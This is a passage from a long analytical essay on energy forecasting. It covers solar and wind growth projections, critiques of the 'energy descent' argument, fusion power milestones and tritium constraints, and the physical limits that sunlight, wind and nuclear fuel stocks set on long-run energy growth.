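Logistic curves fitted to early data err in the other direction. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, by Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, compared methods by using each to project wind and solar's shares of world electricity in 2023 from data up to 2015.

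| Method | Onshore wind in 2023 | Solar in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential fit | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic fit | 5% | 1.5% |
| Their own model | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

*Electricity in international comparison* (2025) reports that solar and wind in many regions have followed a logistic curve at a remarkably uniform rate for 25 years. That may well be true, but as with Hubbert's curves for oil, data from before the slowdown can't determine where the curve will flatten.

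Jakhmola and colleagues looked at individual countries instead. They found that solar and wind first grow erratically, then accelerate, then grow at a fairly steady rate for a long time, with occasional spurts when policy changes. They simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each and trained a model to predict global growth from the leading countries' growth so far. Its median projection for 2050 has onshore wind supplying 26% of the world's electricity and solar 21%, with a one-in-twenty chance that either exceeds about 47%.

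The solar projection already looks low. Its median for 2030 is 12.3% of electricity, but adding 600 GW of capacity a year would bring solar to about 16% by then, assuming electricity demand keeps growing by 3% a year and grids can absorb the output.

### What sets the later rate

Factories can already make more than 1,000 GW of panels a year, well above what anyone expects to install, so they do not limit growth at the moment. They would if growth stayed exponential. In the last year of the 30% path, the world would have to install about 37,000 GW, over fifty times as much as in 2025. After that, replacing old panels in a fleet that supplies 600 EJ would take only about 5,300 GW a year.

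Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy (2025), in *Beyond 2050*, model an industry in this position by letting capacity follow a logistic curve, K ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/τ)), where K is the final capacity, t₀ is the midpoint and τ sets how quickly the curve rises. New installation peaks at K/(4τ) a year, and replacement settles at K/L, where L is the average lifetime. When τ is less than about 0.3 of L, so that companies install 70% of the fleet within one lifetime, production overshoots and then swings as each generation of panels wears out. For solar, they estimate swings of 15–60% of world production. Wind grows more slowly and doesn't overshoot.

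The lifetimes of solar panels and wind turbines are uncertain. Most estimates for panels are about 30 years, but one that allows for owners replacing working panels with better ones is about 15. Turbines in Denmark and Germany have lasted about 18 years on average. A shorter lifetime means more of each year's production replaces old equipment instead of adding capacity.

Grids and storage matter more in the near term. Averaged over day and night in all weather, the world's solar panels produce about 12% of their maximum output. If solar supplied 12% of a grid's electricity over the year, the panels' maximum output would therefore equal the grid's average demand, and they could meet nearly all demand at noon on a clear day. The threshold is somewhat higher in practice, because panels rarely all peak together and those in sunny places average more than 12%. Past that point, more panels mostly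 produce electricity at hours when there is already enough. The surplus has to be stored, sent elsewhere or put to a new use at midday, or the panels have to be switched off.

Øvrebø reports BloombergNEF's view that several large markets are already reaching saturation, with operators having to shut panels off for more hours and getting lower prices for their power. China's 2026 slump followed a rule change that made solar and wind companies sell at market prices, which were far below what they had received before. Battery capacity grew 66% in 2025, according to Ember, and if storage keeps growing that quickly, it could raise solar's ceiling considerably. The industry still expects total solar capacity to grow from about 3,000 GW to over 6,600 GW by 2030, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* (2026).

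Finally, the equipment that uses energy wears out slowly. A car lasts 15 years or more, and a smelter lasts 20 to 50. More than a quarter of new cars sold in 2025 were electric, but even if every new car were electric from tomorrow, petrol cars would remain common until the 2040s. Owners can scrap equipment early, but that means discarding equipment that still works.

If growth stays linear, with solar adding 2.3 EJ a year and wind 0.7 EJ, the two will add about 73 EJ by 2050, after allowing for old panels wearing out. Keeping primary energy on its 1.4% path would take about 247 EJ. Wind and solar would supply less than a third of that, and nuclear and hydropower are growing far too slowly to fill the gap.

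Wind and solar could meet a much larger share of the growth in useful energy than in primary energy. Useful energy is about 200 EJ today, and 1.4% annual growth would require another 83 EJ by 2050. If 80% of the added electricity becomes useful, wind and solar would supply about 58 EJ, or 70% of that increase. Modestly faster installation or somewhat more efficient use of fossil fuels would cover the rest. Useful energy could therefore keep growing at close to its recent rate while primary energy falls far behind its own.

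### The energy descent argument

*The great energy descent (short version)* (2022) argues that total energy will shrink, and economic output with it, because fossil fuels will peak in the coming decades and the alternatives depend on fossil fuels and scarce metals and take too long to build. The post appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, and won a prize in a contest for criticism of the movement. Its author put the chance of such a descent at over 85%, and changed several views in response to detailed comments.

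**Fossil fuels will peak soon.** The author expected oil production to decline before 2040 and thought it might never again reach its November 2018 level. Production has since passed that level. It is still likely to peak before 2040, but probably because demand peaks, which would leave no gap for other sources to fill.

One objection is that the alternatives themselves need fossil fuels, because diesel trucks carry panels and ore, and coal and gas provide the heat for steel and cement. Commenters replied that this describes how factories work today and that electric trucks and hydrogen-based steel already exist. The author had doubted that heavy trucks could run on batteries, but conceded the point after a commenter mentioned Volvo's electric trucks, which can go 300–400 km on a charge. In China, more than a fifth of new heavy trucks sold in 2025 were electric. The remaining objection, that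 replacing the world's trucks and furnaces would take decades, is fair.

Making solar panels, at least, takes little fossil fuel. In about a year, a modern panel produces as much energy as it took to make, so making all the panels installed in 2025 took roughly 2.5 EJ, or 0.4% of world energy supply. Even a much smaller fossil fuel industry could provide that.

The author's claim that there isn't enough metal relies heavily on a report by Simon Michaux of the Geological Survey of Finland, who calculated that the world lacks the minerals to replace fossil fuels. Much of his result comes from assuming that about a month of battery storage is needed to get through the winter. One commenter argued that two days would usually be enough if countries built extra panels and turbines and connected their grids. A 60 kWh car battery contains about 6 kg of lithium, or 0.1 kg per kWh. At that rate, storing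 a month of the world's present electricity would take about 260 million tonnes of lithium, nearly three times the 89 million tonnes of known resources that the commenter cited. Storing two days' worth would take about 18 million tonnes, less than present reserves of around 30 million.

The same commenter calculated that the 89 million tonnes of resources would be enough for 14 billion cars, ten times as many as exist. Reserves alone would cover about 5 billion cars, still more than three times as many as exist. Companies are also selling batteries made with sodium instead of lithium, and many car makers have dropped cobalt. The author replied that the criticism had reduced their confidence in Michaux's work.

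Copper is a harder case, because nearly everything electrical uses it and ore quality is falling. Solar installations contain about 3 kg per kilowatt, so building 600 GW a year uses 1.8 million tonnes, about 8% of what the world mines annually. A fleet supplying 600 EJ would contain nearly 500 million tonnes, about half of present reserves, before counting cables or batteries. The final year of 30% growth would use about 110 million tonnes, almost five times the world's annual output. Copper therefore seems to limit the speed of the build-up more than its eventual size. By the author's figures, new mines take 7–15 years to open, so a shortage in the 2030s is quite possible. Aluminium can replace copper in many uses, though the cables have to be thicker.

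**The alternatives return too little energy.** Energy return on investment is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent obtaining it. If the ratio is E, the share left for everything else is 1 − 1/E. That share is 97% at a ratio of 30, 90% at 10 and still 80% at 5, but only 50% at 2. The author pointed out that most past societies had a ratio above 10 and doubted that a complex society could manage on less.

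Published ratios of energy returned to energy invested often measure fossil fuels at the well or mine but solar as electricity. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Energy*, Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues corrected for this by tracing fossil fuels to useful energy, and found a return of only about 3.5. Wind or solar electricity would need a return of about 4.6 to provide the same benefit, and they concluded that it exceeds that even after allowing for its variability. If a modern society needed a ratio above 10 at the point of use, it would already have collapsed. The author later accepted the critics' figures for renewables.

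Very fast growth uses up much of the energy a new source produces. If solar panels take a year to repay the energy used to make them and the fleet grows by 30% a year, about 30% of its output in effect goes into making more panels. With a three-year payback, nearly all of it would go there. This was a worry for solar a few decades ago.

Shares of primary energy make fossil fuels look harder to replace than they are. One author compared these shares to argue that renewables are too small to replace fossil fuels. Evans and Nam cite the example of world transport, where 105 units of energy, almost all of it oil, produce only 20 units of movement.

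Whether useful energy falls depends on how quickly fossil fuels decline. Wind and solar output grows by about 3 EJ of electricity a year, of which perhaps 2.4 EJ becomes useful energy. Since about a third of fossil energy becomes useful, that growth could make up for a fall in fossil fuel use of about 7 EJ a year, or 1.4% of the present total, if people switched to electric machines as fast as the fuel disappeared. If fossil supply fell by 3% a year and wind and solar installation continued at its present pace, useful energy would drop.

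The author came to agree with much of this. In later replies they wrote that renewables had improved faster than almost anyone expected, and gave a higher probability to a transition in which energy keeps growing. They also withdrew a claim that the world would use as much energy in the next 30 years as in the past 10,000. They still worried about a sudden shortage, especially of diesel, before trucks and farms can run on anything else. The Hormuz crisis has been a partial test of this, and world oil use fell by only about 1.6%, though some countries fared much worse. Storing summer electricity for the winter is also unsolved at scale, since turning it into hydrogen and back loses 60–70% of it, and for now most grids would fall back on gas.

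Installations can't suddenly triple to make up for a rapid loss of oil or gas. The descent argument is therefore useful as a warning about how fast other sources can take over, but it doesn't show that energy supply must decline.

### Signs that a transition estimate is wrong

- A percentage rate runs past saturation. Solar output overtakes total electricity demand, or annual installations end up many times higher than the fleet would ever need for replacement. Converting the last year of the forecast into gigawatts and tonnes of copper usually exposes this.
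- The forecaster fitted a logistic curve to a technology that hasn't slowed down yet. Leaving out the last five years of data and refitting will often move the ceiling by a factor of two or more.
- Capacity stands in for energy. A thousand gigawatts of solar panels produce about 120 GW on average, while a thousand gigawatts of nuclear reactors produce 800 or more.
- The world copies its fastest country. France and Pakistan bought equipment or fuel from elsewhere, and their success was mostly in electricity.
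- A fuel's falling share passes for falling use. Coal's share of world energy has halved since 1910, while the amount burned has risen several times over.
- All new capacity counts as growth. After a few decades, much of it only replaces worn-out panels and turbines.
- The list of materials never changes. Estimates that assume today's battery chemistry for the next thirty years tend to find shortages that substitution would avoid.
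- One year decides the trend. The 2026 fall in solar installations could be the start of linear growth or a Chinese policy change working its way through the figures, and it will take until about 2030 to tell.

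## Dating fusion power and its build-up

Forecasters who expect energy supply to keep growing after fossil fuels level off often count on nuclear fusion. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does, whereas today's reactors split heavy ones. Nuclei repel each other and join only when they collide very fast, so a fusion reactor has to heat its fuel to over 100 million degrees Celsius and hold it together long enough for many collisions.

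Most planned fusion power plants would burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because these fuse most readily. Each reaction makes a helium nucleus, which carries 20% of the energy and helps keep the fuel hot, and a neutron, which carries the other 80%. The plant would catch the neutrons in a thick layer around the fuel, called the blanket, and use their heat to drive a turbine.

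People who say that fusion is some number of years away may mean any of five milestones, and a forecast needs a separate date for each:

- Gain above 1. The fuel releases more fusion energy than the heating put into it.
- Net electricity. A whole plant generates more electricity than it uses.
- Tritium breeding. The plant makes at least as much tritium as it burns.
- Affordable, reliable operation. The plant runs most of the year at a price that customers will pay.
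- A fleet large enough to matter. One per cent of today's world energy supply, or about 190 GW, is a convenient threshold.

So far researchers have reached only the first, at a single laboratory.

### Gain above 1

Fusion gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fired 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 MJ of fusion energy back, a gain of 1.5. A shot in 2025 reached a gain of about 4. Kaufman reports in *'It'll take more': CFS nets another $1B to chase nuclear fusion dream* that the laboratory had repeated its success 11 times by July 2026.

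NIF is a long way from being a power plant. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) puts the electricity its lasers drew for the 2022 shot at 422 MJ, so the fusion energy was less than 1% of the electricity used. NIF's lasers also fire one to three times a day, while a laser power plant would need about ten shots a second, as the physicist Arianna Gleason explains in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*

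The gain, Q, that a fusion power plant needs depends on how efficiently it heats its fuel. For each unit of heating, the plant gets Q + 1 units of heat, and a turbine turns about 40% of that into electricity. If the heating equipment is 50% efficient, one unit of heating takes two units of electricity. The plant breaks even when 0.4 × (Q + 1) = 2, so Q has to be 4, before allowing for pumps and magnets. With lasers that are 10% efficient, Q has to be 24. With NIF's lasers, which are about 0.5% efficient, Q has to be about 500.

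Tokamaks, which hold the fuel in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field, are the machines closest to a power plant. Governments have built over 150 since the 1960s, and none has passed a gain of 1. The JET tokamak in England set the record of 0.67 in 1997. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. SPARC was about 80% complete in August 2026, and the company expects it to show a gain above 1 in 2027. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) gives SPARC's expected fusion power as 50–100 MW and its expected gain as above 10.

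SPARC is much smaller than earlier designs for a gain of 10 because its magnets, made from a newer kind of superconductor, reach 12.2 tesla. At a given plasma shape and ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field gives sixteen times the power. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, quotes the company's head of plasma physics as saying there is "some margin". The source is a company blog, but its reasoning is sound, because a machine designed for a gain of 10 can fall far short of that and still exceed a gain of 1.

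Seven partners, including the European Union, China and the United States, are building ITER, a much larger tokamak, in France. It also aims for a gain of 10. The partners once planned to start burning tritium in 2035, but *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (Rafelski and Steinmetz, 2026) gives the date as 2039. ITER will not generate electricity. China is also building its own tokamak, BEST, which it hopes to finish in 2027. Kaufman cites a US Senate report that estimated China's spending on commercial fusion at $6.5–13 billion since 2021, compared with a US federal fusion research budget of $790 million in 2024.

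### Net electricity

In June 2026 the American company Realta Fusion lit a row of light bulbs with power from a fusion machine. Lobner's *First generation of electric power from a fusion machine reported* (2026) compares this with an early milestone for fission, presumably the four bulbs that a reactor in Idaho lit in 1951. No fusion machine has yet produced more electricity than it used.

Commonwealth wants to do so with ARC, a plant in Virginia that it plans to connect to the grid in the early 2030s. In June it published five peer-reviewed papers on the design. According to an Ars Technica summary reposted in Slashdot's *Commonwealth Fusion Makes the Physics Case For Its 400 MW Reactor*, ARC would turn 1.13 GW of fusion power into 500 MW of electricity, of which it would use 100 MW, leaving 400 MW to sell. But the fusion power could range from 0.9 to 1.3 GW. If the plant's own use stayed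 the same, it would have about 300 to 475 MW to sell.

Gibney (2026) reports in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* that some researchers think the papers can't settle much until a reactor is running. SPARC will test the physics but has no equipment for extracting heat, so ARC will be the first test of the rest of the plant.

Helion, a company in Washington state, has the earliest date for fusion power. In 2023 it signed a contract to open a plant by 2028 and supply Microsoft with 50 MW by 2029. Its machines fire two rings of plasma (gas so hot that its electrons have separated from their atoms) at each other, compress them where they merge, and recover electricity directly as the plasma pushes back against the magnetic field. To break even while recovering 95% of the energy in each pulse, the machine would need fusion to add about 5% to that energy. At the 85%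 recovery that Helion estimates from its models, fusion would have to add about 18%.

Several physicists doubt that Helion's plasma will behave as it needs to. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* gives the objections and the company's replies:

- John Slough, whose research led to the company, thinks that smashing the rings together so fast makes them unstable and destroys the field that confines them. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, answers that Slough's models are dated and that each pulse ends before many instabilities can grow.
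- Karl Lackner's group at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics disputes Helion's assumption that its nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Ordinary collisions even out the temperatures, which raises the energy needed. Helion again replies that its pulses are short enough.
- Helion eventually wants to burn deuterium with helium-3, which makes fewer neutrons. That reaction needs about 200 million degrees, and helium-3 is so scarce that Helion would have to make it.

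The speed of the pulses could answer the first two objections, but only measurements can show whether it does, and Helion publishes little data on its plasma. The company projected net electricity by 2024 but has not published results showing that it succeeded. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, September 2026) reported that the company was hedging on its timeline. A forecaster should probably give its 2028 date little weight.

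### Tritium

Tritium hardly exists in nature, because half of it decays every 12.3 years. The commercial stock is about 30 kg, mostly from heavy-water fission reactors. Rafelski and Steinmetz calculate that a fusion plant delivering 1 GW of electricity would burn about 160 kg a year. ARC would therefore burn about 64 kg a year, about twice the commercial stock.

Fusion plants will have to make their own tritium. When a neutron from the reaction hits lithium in the blanket around the plasma, it produces a tritium nucleus. Each fusion uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so any neutron that escapes or hits something else leaves the plant one tritium nucleus short. Designers make up for these losses with materials such as beryllium or lead, which release two neutrons when a fast one strikes them. The tritium breeding ratio is the number of tritium nuclei made for each one burned,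 and designers think blankets can reach at most about 1.2. Nobody has bred tritium outside a laboratory. Andrew Sowder of the Electric Power Research Institute told Utility Dive that blanket technology was immature everywhere, though he thought it could work at scale.

Rafelski and Steinmetz conclude that tokamaks have no future in electricity supply, because catching the fast neutrons while breeding fuel may be harder than fusion itself. This is a central, unsolved problem, but the alternatives they favour, which make few neutrons, are much harder to ignite. The easiest of these, deuterium with helium-3, has a peak reaction probability about a sixth that of deuterium with tritium, and reaching that peak takes four times the collision energy.

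A new plant also needs tritium to start, before its blanket has made any. Only a small percentage of the tritium injected burns on each pass, and the rest sits in pumps, pipes and purification equipment on its way back. Estimates of the starting stock vary widely:

- *MANTA* (2024), a design for a pilot plant, needs 0.44 kg.
- *Yinsen* (2026), a design for a small reactor for ships, needs about 0.43 g per megawatt of fusion power, which would be 0.48 kg for a plant of ARC's size.
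- *A Community Plan for Fusion Energy and Discovery Plasma Sciences* (2020), by US researchers, expected a pilot plant to need 1–2 kg.
- *Simultaneous Enhancement of Tritium Burn Efficiency and Fusion Power* (2024) found that a machine like an early version of ARC would need over 10 kg to run at full power on ordinary fuel.

Today's tritium stock could start 60 plants if each needs half a kilogram, but only three if each needs 10 kg. Operators can reduce the amount needed to start a plant by running with less tritium in the plasma, but *On the Relationship Between Plasma and Tritium Fuel Cycle* (2026) points out that this also reduces the fusion power and therefore the tritium bred.

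After the first few plants, the existing ones have to breed the starting stock for new ones. If a plant needs a starting stock of I kilograms, burns B kilograms a year and breeds a fraction s more than it burns after losses, it takes I ÷ (s × B − 0.056 × I) years to breed the stock for one more plant. The last term is there because 5.6% of the stored tritium decays each year. With ARC's 64 kg a year, the results are:

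| Starting stock | 2% surplus | 5% surplus | 15% surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 10 months | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| 10 kg | 14 years | 3.8 years | 1.1 years |

If only tritium limited growth, the fleet would double in about 70% of these times, because new plants begin breeding tritium before older ones have bred enough to start another. Tritium could therefore be anything from irrelevant to the main limit on growth, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured in a working plant. Operators could start a plant on deuterium alone and let it breed tritium slowly, but they would lose months of output.

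### Reliability and cost

Fast neutrons damage metal and make it radioactive, so ARC's designers expect to replace its inner vessel every one to two years. The reactor would run in 15-minute pulses with a minute between them, or about 33,000 pulses a year. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial power within a decade, but only in short bursts, perhaps of 20 seconds or less.

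Cost is even less certain. Physics Today's *Investors flock to MIT fusion spinoff* (2021) reports that Commonwealth estimated in 2018 that SPARC would cost $400 million. The company has since raised $4 billion, though that money also pays for work on ARC.

Steam plants also need turbines, generators and cooling, no matter what heats the water. A commenter under the Slashdot post argued that these parts alone would cost about $4 per watt, twice as much as solar panels with storage. The comparison is misleading because a watt of panels supplies only 0.12–0.25 watts on average over the year, depending on the site, so $2 becomes $8–17 per average watt. Another commenter guessed that ARC would cost about $5 billion and later copies $2 billion, or $12.50 and $5 per watt. If those guesses are right, the first plant would struggle to compete with solar, but later ones might beat it. However, the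 guesses don't account for replacement vessels or time spent on repairs.

### The record of fusion forecasts

In 1968 the engineer David Rose predicted that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*. On that schedule, fusion would have reached the grid by 2003 at the latest. A 1980 US law called for a demonstration plant at the turn of the century.

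The US plan of 1976 was more careful, because its date for a demonstration plant depended on funding. The Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, considered five levels of funding. It projected a plant in 1990 at the highest level, in 2005 at a moderate one, and never at the lowest, which held funding roughly constant. Actual funding later fell below that lowest level, so fusion's supporters often say that the forecast was correct.

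The plan shows that a date means little without a budget, but not that more money would have produced a plant by 1990, because the planners couldn't know what their research would find. In the early 1980s, for example, physicists learned that tokamaks lose heat faster the harder they are heated. Funding is now much higher. Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

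*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that estimated how many years away fusion energy was. The table adds the dates those estimates imply, which are more informative than the number of years.

| Time of writing | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| About 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
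| About 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
| About 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

Over twenty years the expected date for fusion power moved almost thirty years later, then stopped moving. This is the best evidence that the old joke about fusion always being 30 years away is out of date, but it isn't strong. The review counts 45 forecasts, and about a dozen of them only repeat some version of the joke. A straight line through the data shows no statistically significant trend. A curve fits better, but much of the recent improvement comes from companies' own targets. Takeda also co-founded a fusion company.

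A physicist with 60 years in the field wrote in Physics Today that the promised wait for fusion power has always equalled the age of the research programme. By that rule, fusion power would now be about 75 years away.

### Choosing a date for the first plant

Fusion companies' target dates are promises to investors, and start-ups struggle to raise money without an early date. Forecasters should keep these targets separate from estimates by people who aren't selling a plant.

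| Who | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | 50 MW for Microsoft | 2028–2029 |
| TAE Technologies | Net energy from a pilot | 2031 |
| Commonwealth | 400 MW on the grid | Early 2030s |
| General Fusion | Net energy gain | 2035 |
| Troy Carter, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Pilot plant | Feasible in the 2030s |
| Steven Cowley, Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory | Pilot with net electricity | Late 2030s |
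| Steven Cowley | Commercial plant | Around 2050 |
| China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) | Commercial plants | By 2050 |

CNNC's date comes from Hackaday's *China claims commercial nuclear fusion by 2050 as Germany goes stellarator* (2025). Like the companies, CNNC plans to build plants, but it isn't trying to attract venture capital and its date is far later. Cowley's commercial date is later than his pilot date because he expects early plants to need about ten years of testing. According to heise online's *US company plans to build first commercial fusion power plant*, Germany's national academy, the Leopoldina, and other institutes expected no fusion plants for at least 20 years, which means the mid-2040s or later. By contrast, the US Department of Energy's roadmap of October 2025 aims for commercial fusion power on the grid by the mid-2030s.

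Past delays give a rough correction for company dates. In 2021 Commonwealth expected SPARC to show a gain above 1 in 2025. It now expects this in 2027, so the wait has grown by half, from four years to six. Fortune (2026) reported in January that SPARC would be nearly complete by the end of the year, but by July the company was giving a date of early to mid-2027. If ARC's planned wait of about six years also grew by half, the plant would start in 2035. That is a reasonable date for a first plant but not a cautious one, since ARC has more untested parts than SPARC.

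### From one plant to 1% of world energy

Suppose one 0.4 GW plant starts in 2035 and the fleet then doubles at regular intervals. Reaching 190 GW requires 475 plants, which is 8.9 doublings (log₂ 475). That takes 27 years if the fleet doubles every three years, and 44 if it doubles every five.

| Assumption | Doubling every 3 years | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 190 GW, first plant in 2035 | 2062 | 2079 |
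| 1% of a supply that grows 1.4% a year | 2064 | 2085 |
| Statisticians count the reactor's heat, as for fission | 2057 | 2071 |
| First commercial plant in 2050 (Cowley) | 2077 | 2094 |

Delaying the first plant delays every later date by the same amount. Slower doubling causes a longer delay, since two extra years for each of nine doublings add up to 18 years. The growth rate after the first plant matters just as much as the plant's date, which forecasters tend to argue about.

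Doubling every three years is fast, but world fission capacity did so between 1960 and 1983, growing from about 1 GW to about 190 GW. Part of that growth came from much larger reactors. It also relied on governments that wanted nuclear power for strategic reasons and on utilities that expected electricity demand to keep rising fast. When these conditions changed, growth almost stopped. Fusion developers would need similar conditions for 27 years.

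The fusion fleet would be small in 2050 under either assumption. If it doubled every three years, it would have 32 plants, which would supply about 0.4 EJ of the extra 247 EJ a year needed for 1.4% growth. Solar panels installed in 2025 will supply over five times as much as those plants.

### Thousands of plants by 2050

Commonwealth Fusion Systems hopes to grow much faster. Its *Scaling from research to reality* gives a goal of thousands of ARC plants on the grid by 2050, and states that going from one plant to 10,000 in two decades takes growth of 50% a year. Growing 50% a year for 20 years would give about 3,300 plants, and reaching 10,000 would take 58%. Ten thousand plants could generate 4,000 GW, more than the world's present average electricity use of about 3,600 GW.

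A more modest reading of "thousands" is 2,000 plants. To reach that number by 2050 from a first plant in 2032, the fleet would have to grow by 53% a year, doubling every 20 months. The company would finish almost 700 plants in 2050, or about 275 GW, and more than 1,000 in 2051. The fission industry added a little over 30 GW in its best year, in the mid-1980s.

Construction time makes this pace harder still. If a plant takes five years to build, a fleet growing by 53% a year needs seven plants under construction for each one running. By 2037 there would be eight plants in operation and about 60 being built. Customers would have ordered those 60 after only a few years of experience, and any design flaw would appear in all of them. If the fleet doubled every three years instead, about two plants would be under construction for each one running.

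Tritium might also rule it out. The fuel would be no obstacle with a starting stock of 1 kg, but with 10 kg and a 5% surplus, it would limit growth to about 30% a year.

Commonwealth's article compares its plans with Tesla, which doubled its car output in a year, and with US aircraft production in the Second World War, which grew by 120% a year. In both cases, factories made products that buyers could use at once. Power plants also need sites, permits, grid connections and turbines, and only some of the work can move into a factory. Fission is the better comparison, and it suggests a few dozen fusion plants by 2050.

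### What fusion changes in the growth assumption

The MIT Energy Initiative's *Funding the fusion revolution* cites scenarios in which fusion supplies from under 10% to about 50% of the world's electricity by 2100. Supplying half of today's electricity would take about 4,600 plants, and a fleet that started with one in 2035 and doubled every five years would reach that number in 2096. But electricity use will probably be several times higher by then, and new energy sources have usually shifted from exponential to linear growth at around 1% of world supply. The upper end of the range therefore requires faster doubling or exponential growth that lasts much longer than fission's did.

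Fusion would change the growth assumption mainly by removing the limit on fuel. Deuterium and lithium are plentiful enough that forecasts of a few centuries could ignore when they run out. That would help a forecaster worried about the size of the coal stock, but not one who needs 1.4% growth in the 2040s, when the limits are the cost of each plant and the number of plants companies can finish in a year. Fusion also would not reduce the waste heat from using all that energy.

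## Checking the total against sunlight and waste heat

A forecast of total energy supply has to stay within what the available sources can provide and the heat the Earth can radiate away. Growth of 1–2% a year stays within both limits for at least a century. After that, land for panels starts to run short if the energy comes from sunlight, and waste heat starts to warm the Earth if it comes from nuclear fuel.

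### Sunlight, wind and other flows

The Sun sends about 174,000 TW to the top of the atmosphere, over 9,000 times the 19 TW people use today. The table compares this and other energy flows with today's use. The last two columns give the years until energy use would equal each flow if it grew by 2.3% a year, the rate Murphy chose for convenience, or by 1%, Kardashev's rate.

| Flow | Size (TW) | Multiple of today's use | Years at 2.3% | Years at 1% |
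|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 | 9,200 | 400 | 915 |
| Panels with 20% efficiency on all land | 7,000 | 370 | 260 | 595 |
| High-altitude winds | over 1,800 | 95 | 200 | 455 |
| Today's solar farms on all land | 804 | 42 | 165 | 375 |
| Winds near the surface | at least 400 | 21 | 135 | 305 |
| Plant growth | about 100 | 5 | 75 | 165 |
| Winds over land, low estimate | 68 | 3.6 | 55 | 130 |
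| Heat from the Earth's interior | about 10 | 0.5 | already passed | already passed |
| Tides | about 1 | 0.05 | already passed | already passed |

*The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for plants, the Earth's interior and tides, but only as orders of magnitude. Farming and forestry already take about a tenth of plant growth. Geothermal and tidal power can help in some places, but they are too small to keep world supply growing.

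Estimates of how much sunlight people could collect differ widely. On Do the Math, Murphy multiplied the 174,000 TW of incoming sunlight by the 70% that the Earth absorbs, the 28% of its surface that is land, and a panel efficiency of 20%, and got about 7,000 TW. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the output of current solar farms, which averages 5.4 watts per square metre of ground over the year. On all the world's land, that comes to 804 TW. The lower figure is the better guide to farms like today's, which leave gaps between the rows. Better panels and tighter spacing could raise it severalfold, but people also need land for other things.

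Solar panels producing 5.4 watts per square metre on 2.4% of the world's land, an area slightly larger than India, would have matched all the energy people used in 2022. Kopparapu and colleagues' largest scenario covers 23% of the land, about the size of Africa, and yields 185 TW. Energy use would reach that level in 100 years at 2.3% annual growth, or in about 230 years at 1%. They expect that covering so much land would damage the climate and local environments.

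Wind is a small part of the solar flow, and turbines slow the air they take energy from. According to *Geophysical limits to global wind power*, turbines could extract at least 400 TW near the surface and more than 1,800 TW from the faster winds high up. *Estimating maximum global land surface wind power extractability and associated climatic consequences* gives 68 TW for land, using a simple method that assumes turbines don't change where the wind is strong.

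The area that turbines need is probably a tighter limit than the total. Studies estimate that very large wind farms produce about 1.5 watts per square metre, so 19 TW would take roughly 13 million square kilometres, the area of China and India combined. *Geophysical potential for wind energy over the open oceans* identifies parts of the North Atlantic that could sustain 6 watts or more, which would cut the area to a quarter, but nobody has built a commercial wind farm in such deep water. Archer, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *The Sky Is the Limit for Wind Power*, calculated that four million turbines could supply 7.5 TW.

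These comparisons understate what wind and sunlight can do, because an economy run on electricity could do today's work with perhaps half as many terawatts. That saving would offset about 30 years of growth at 2.3% a year, or 70 years at 1%.

### Nuclear fuels

Nuclear fuels are stocks, so the expiry-time formula applies. The table assumes that each fuel alone supplies the whole world's 600 EJ a year.

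| Fuel | Energy (EJ) | Lasts at constant use | Lasts at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known uranium, today's reactors | 4,200 | 7 years | 6 years |
| Known uranium, breeder reactors | 640,000 | 1,100 years | 140 years |
| Known thorium | 500,000 | 800 years | 130 years |
| Lithium reserves on land | 560,000 | 900 years | 135 years |
| Lithium in seawater | 4 billion | 7 million years | 520 years |
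| Deuterium in seawater | 15.8 trillion | 26 billion years | 880 years |

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Sufficient uranium resources exist, however investments needed to sustain high nuclear energy* puts identified recoverable uranium at 7.93 million tonnes at the start of 2023. That would last more than 130 years at the present rate of mining, but only because reactors supply so little of the world's energy. Today's reactors split less than 1% of mined uranium. Breeder reactors could get over a hundred times as much energy from each tonne by turning the rest into plutonium and splitting that too, but few countries have built them. Thorium, with known deposits of about 6 million tonnes, also needs a reactor that converts it into something easier to split.

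For fusion plants that breed their own tritium, lithium would run out long before deuterium. Most of the tritium would come from lithium-6, which makes up about 7.5% of natural lithium. On that basis, present reserves of 30 million tonnes hold about as much energy as all the coal, oil and gas still in the ground. Seawater holds thousands of times more lithium, but in extremely dilute form.

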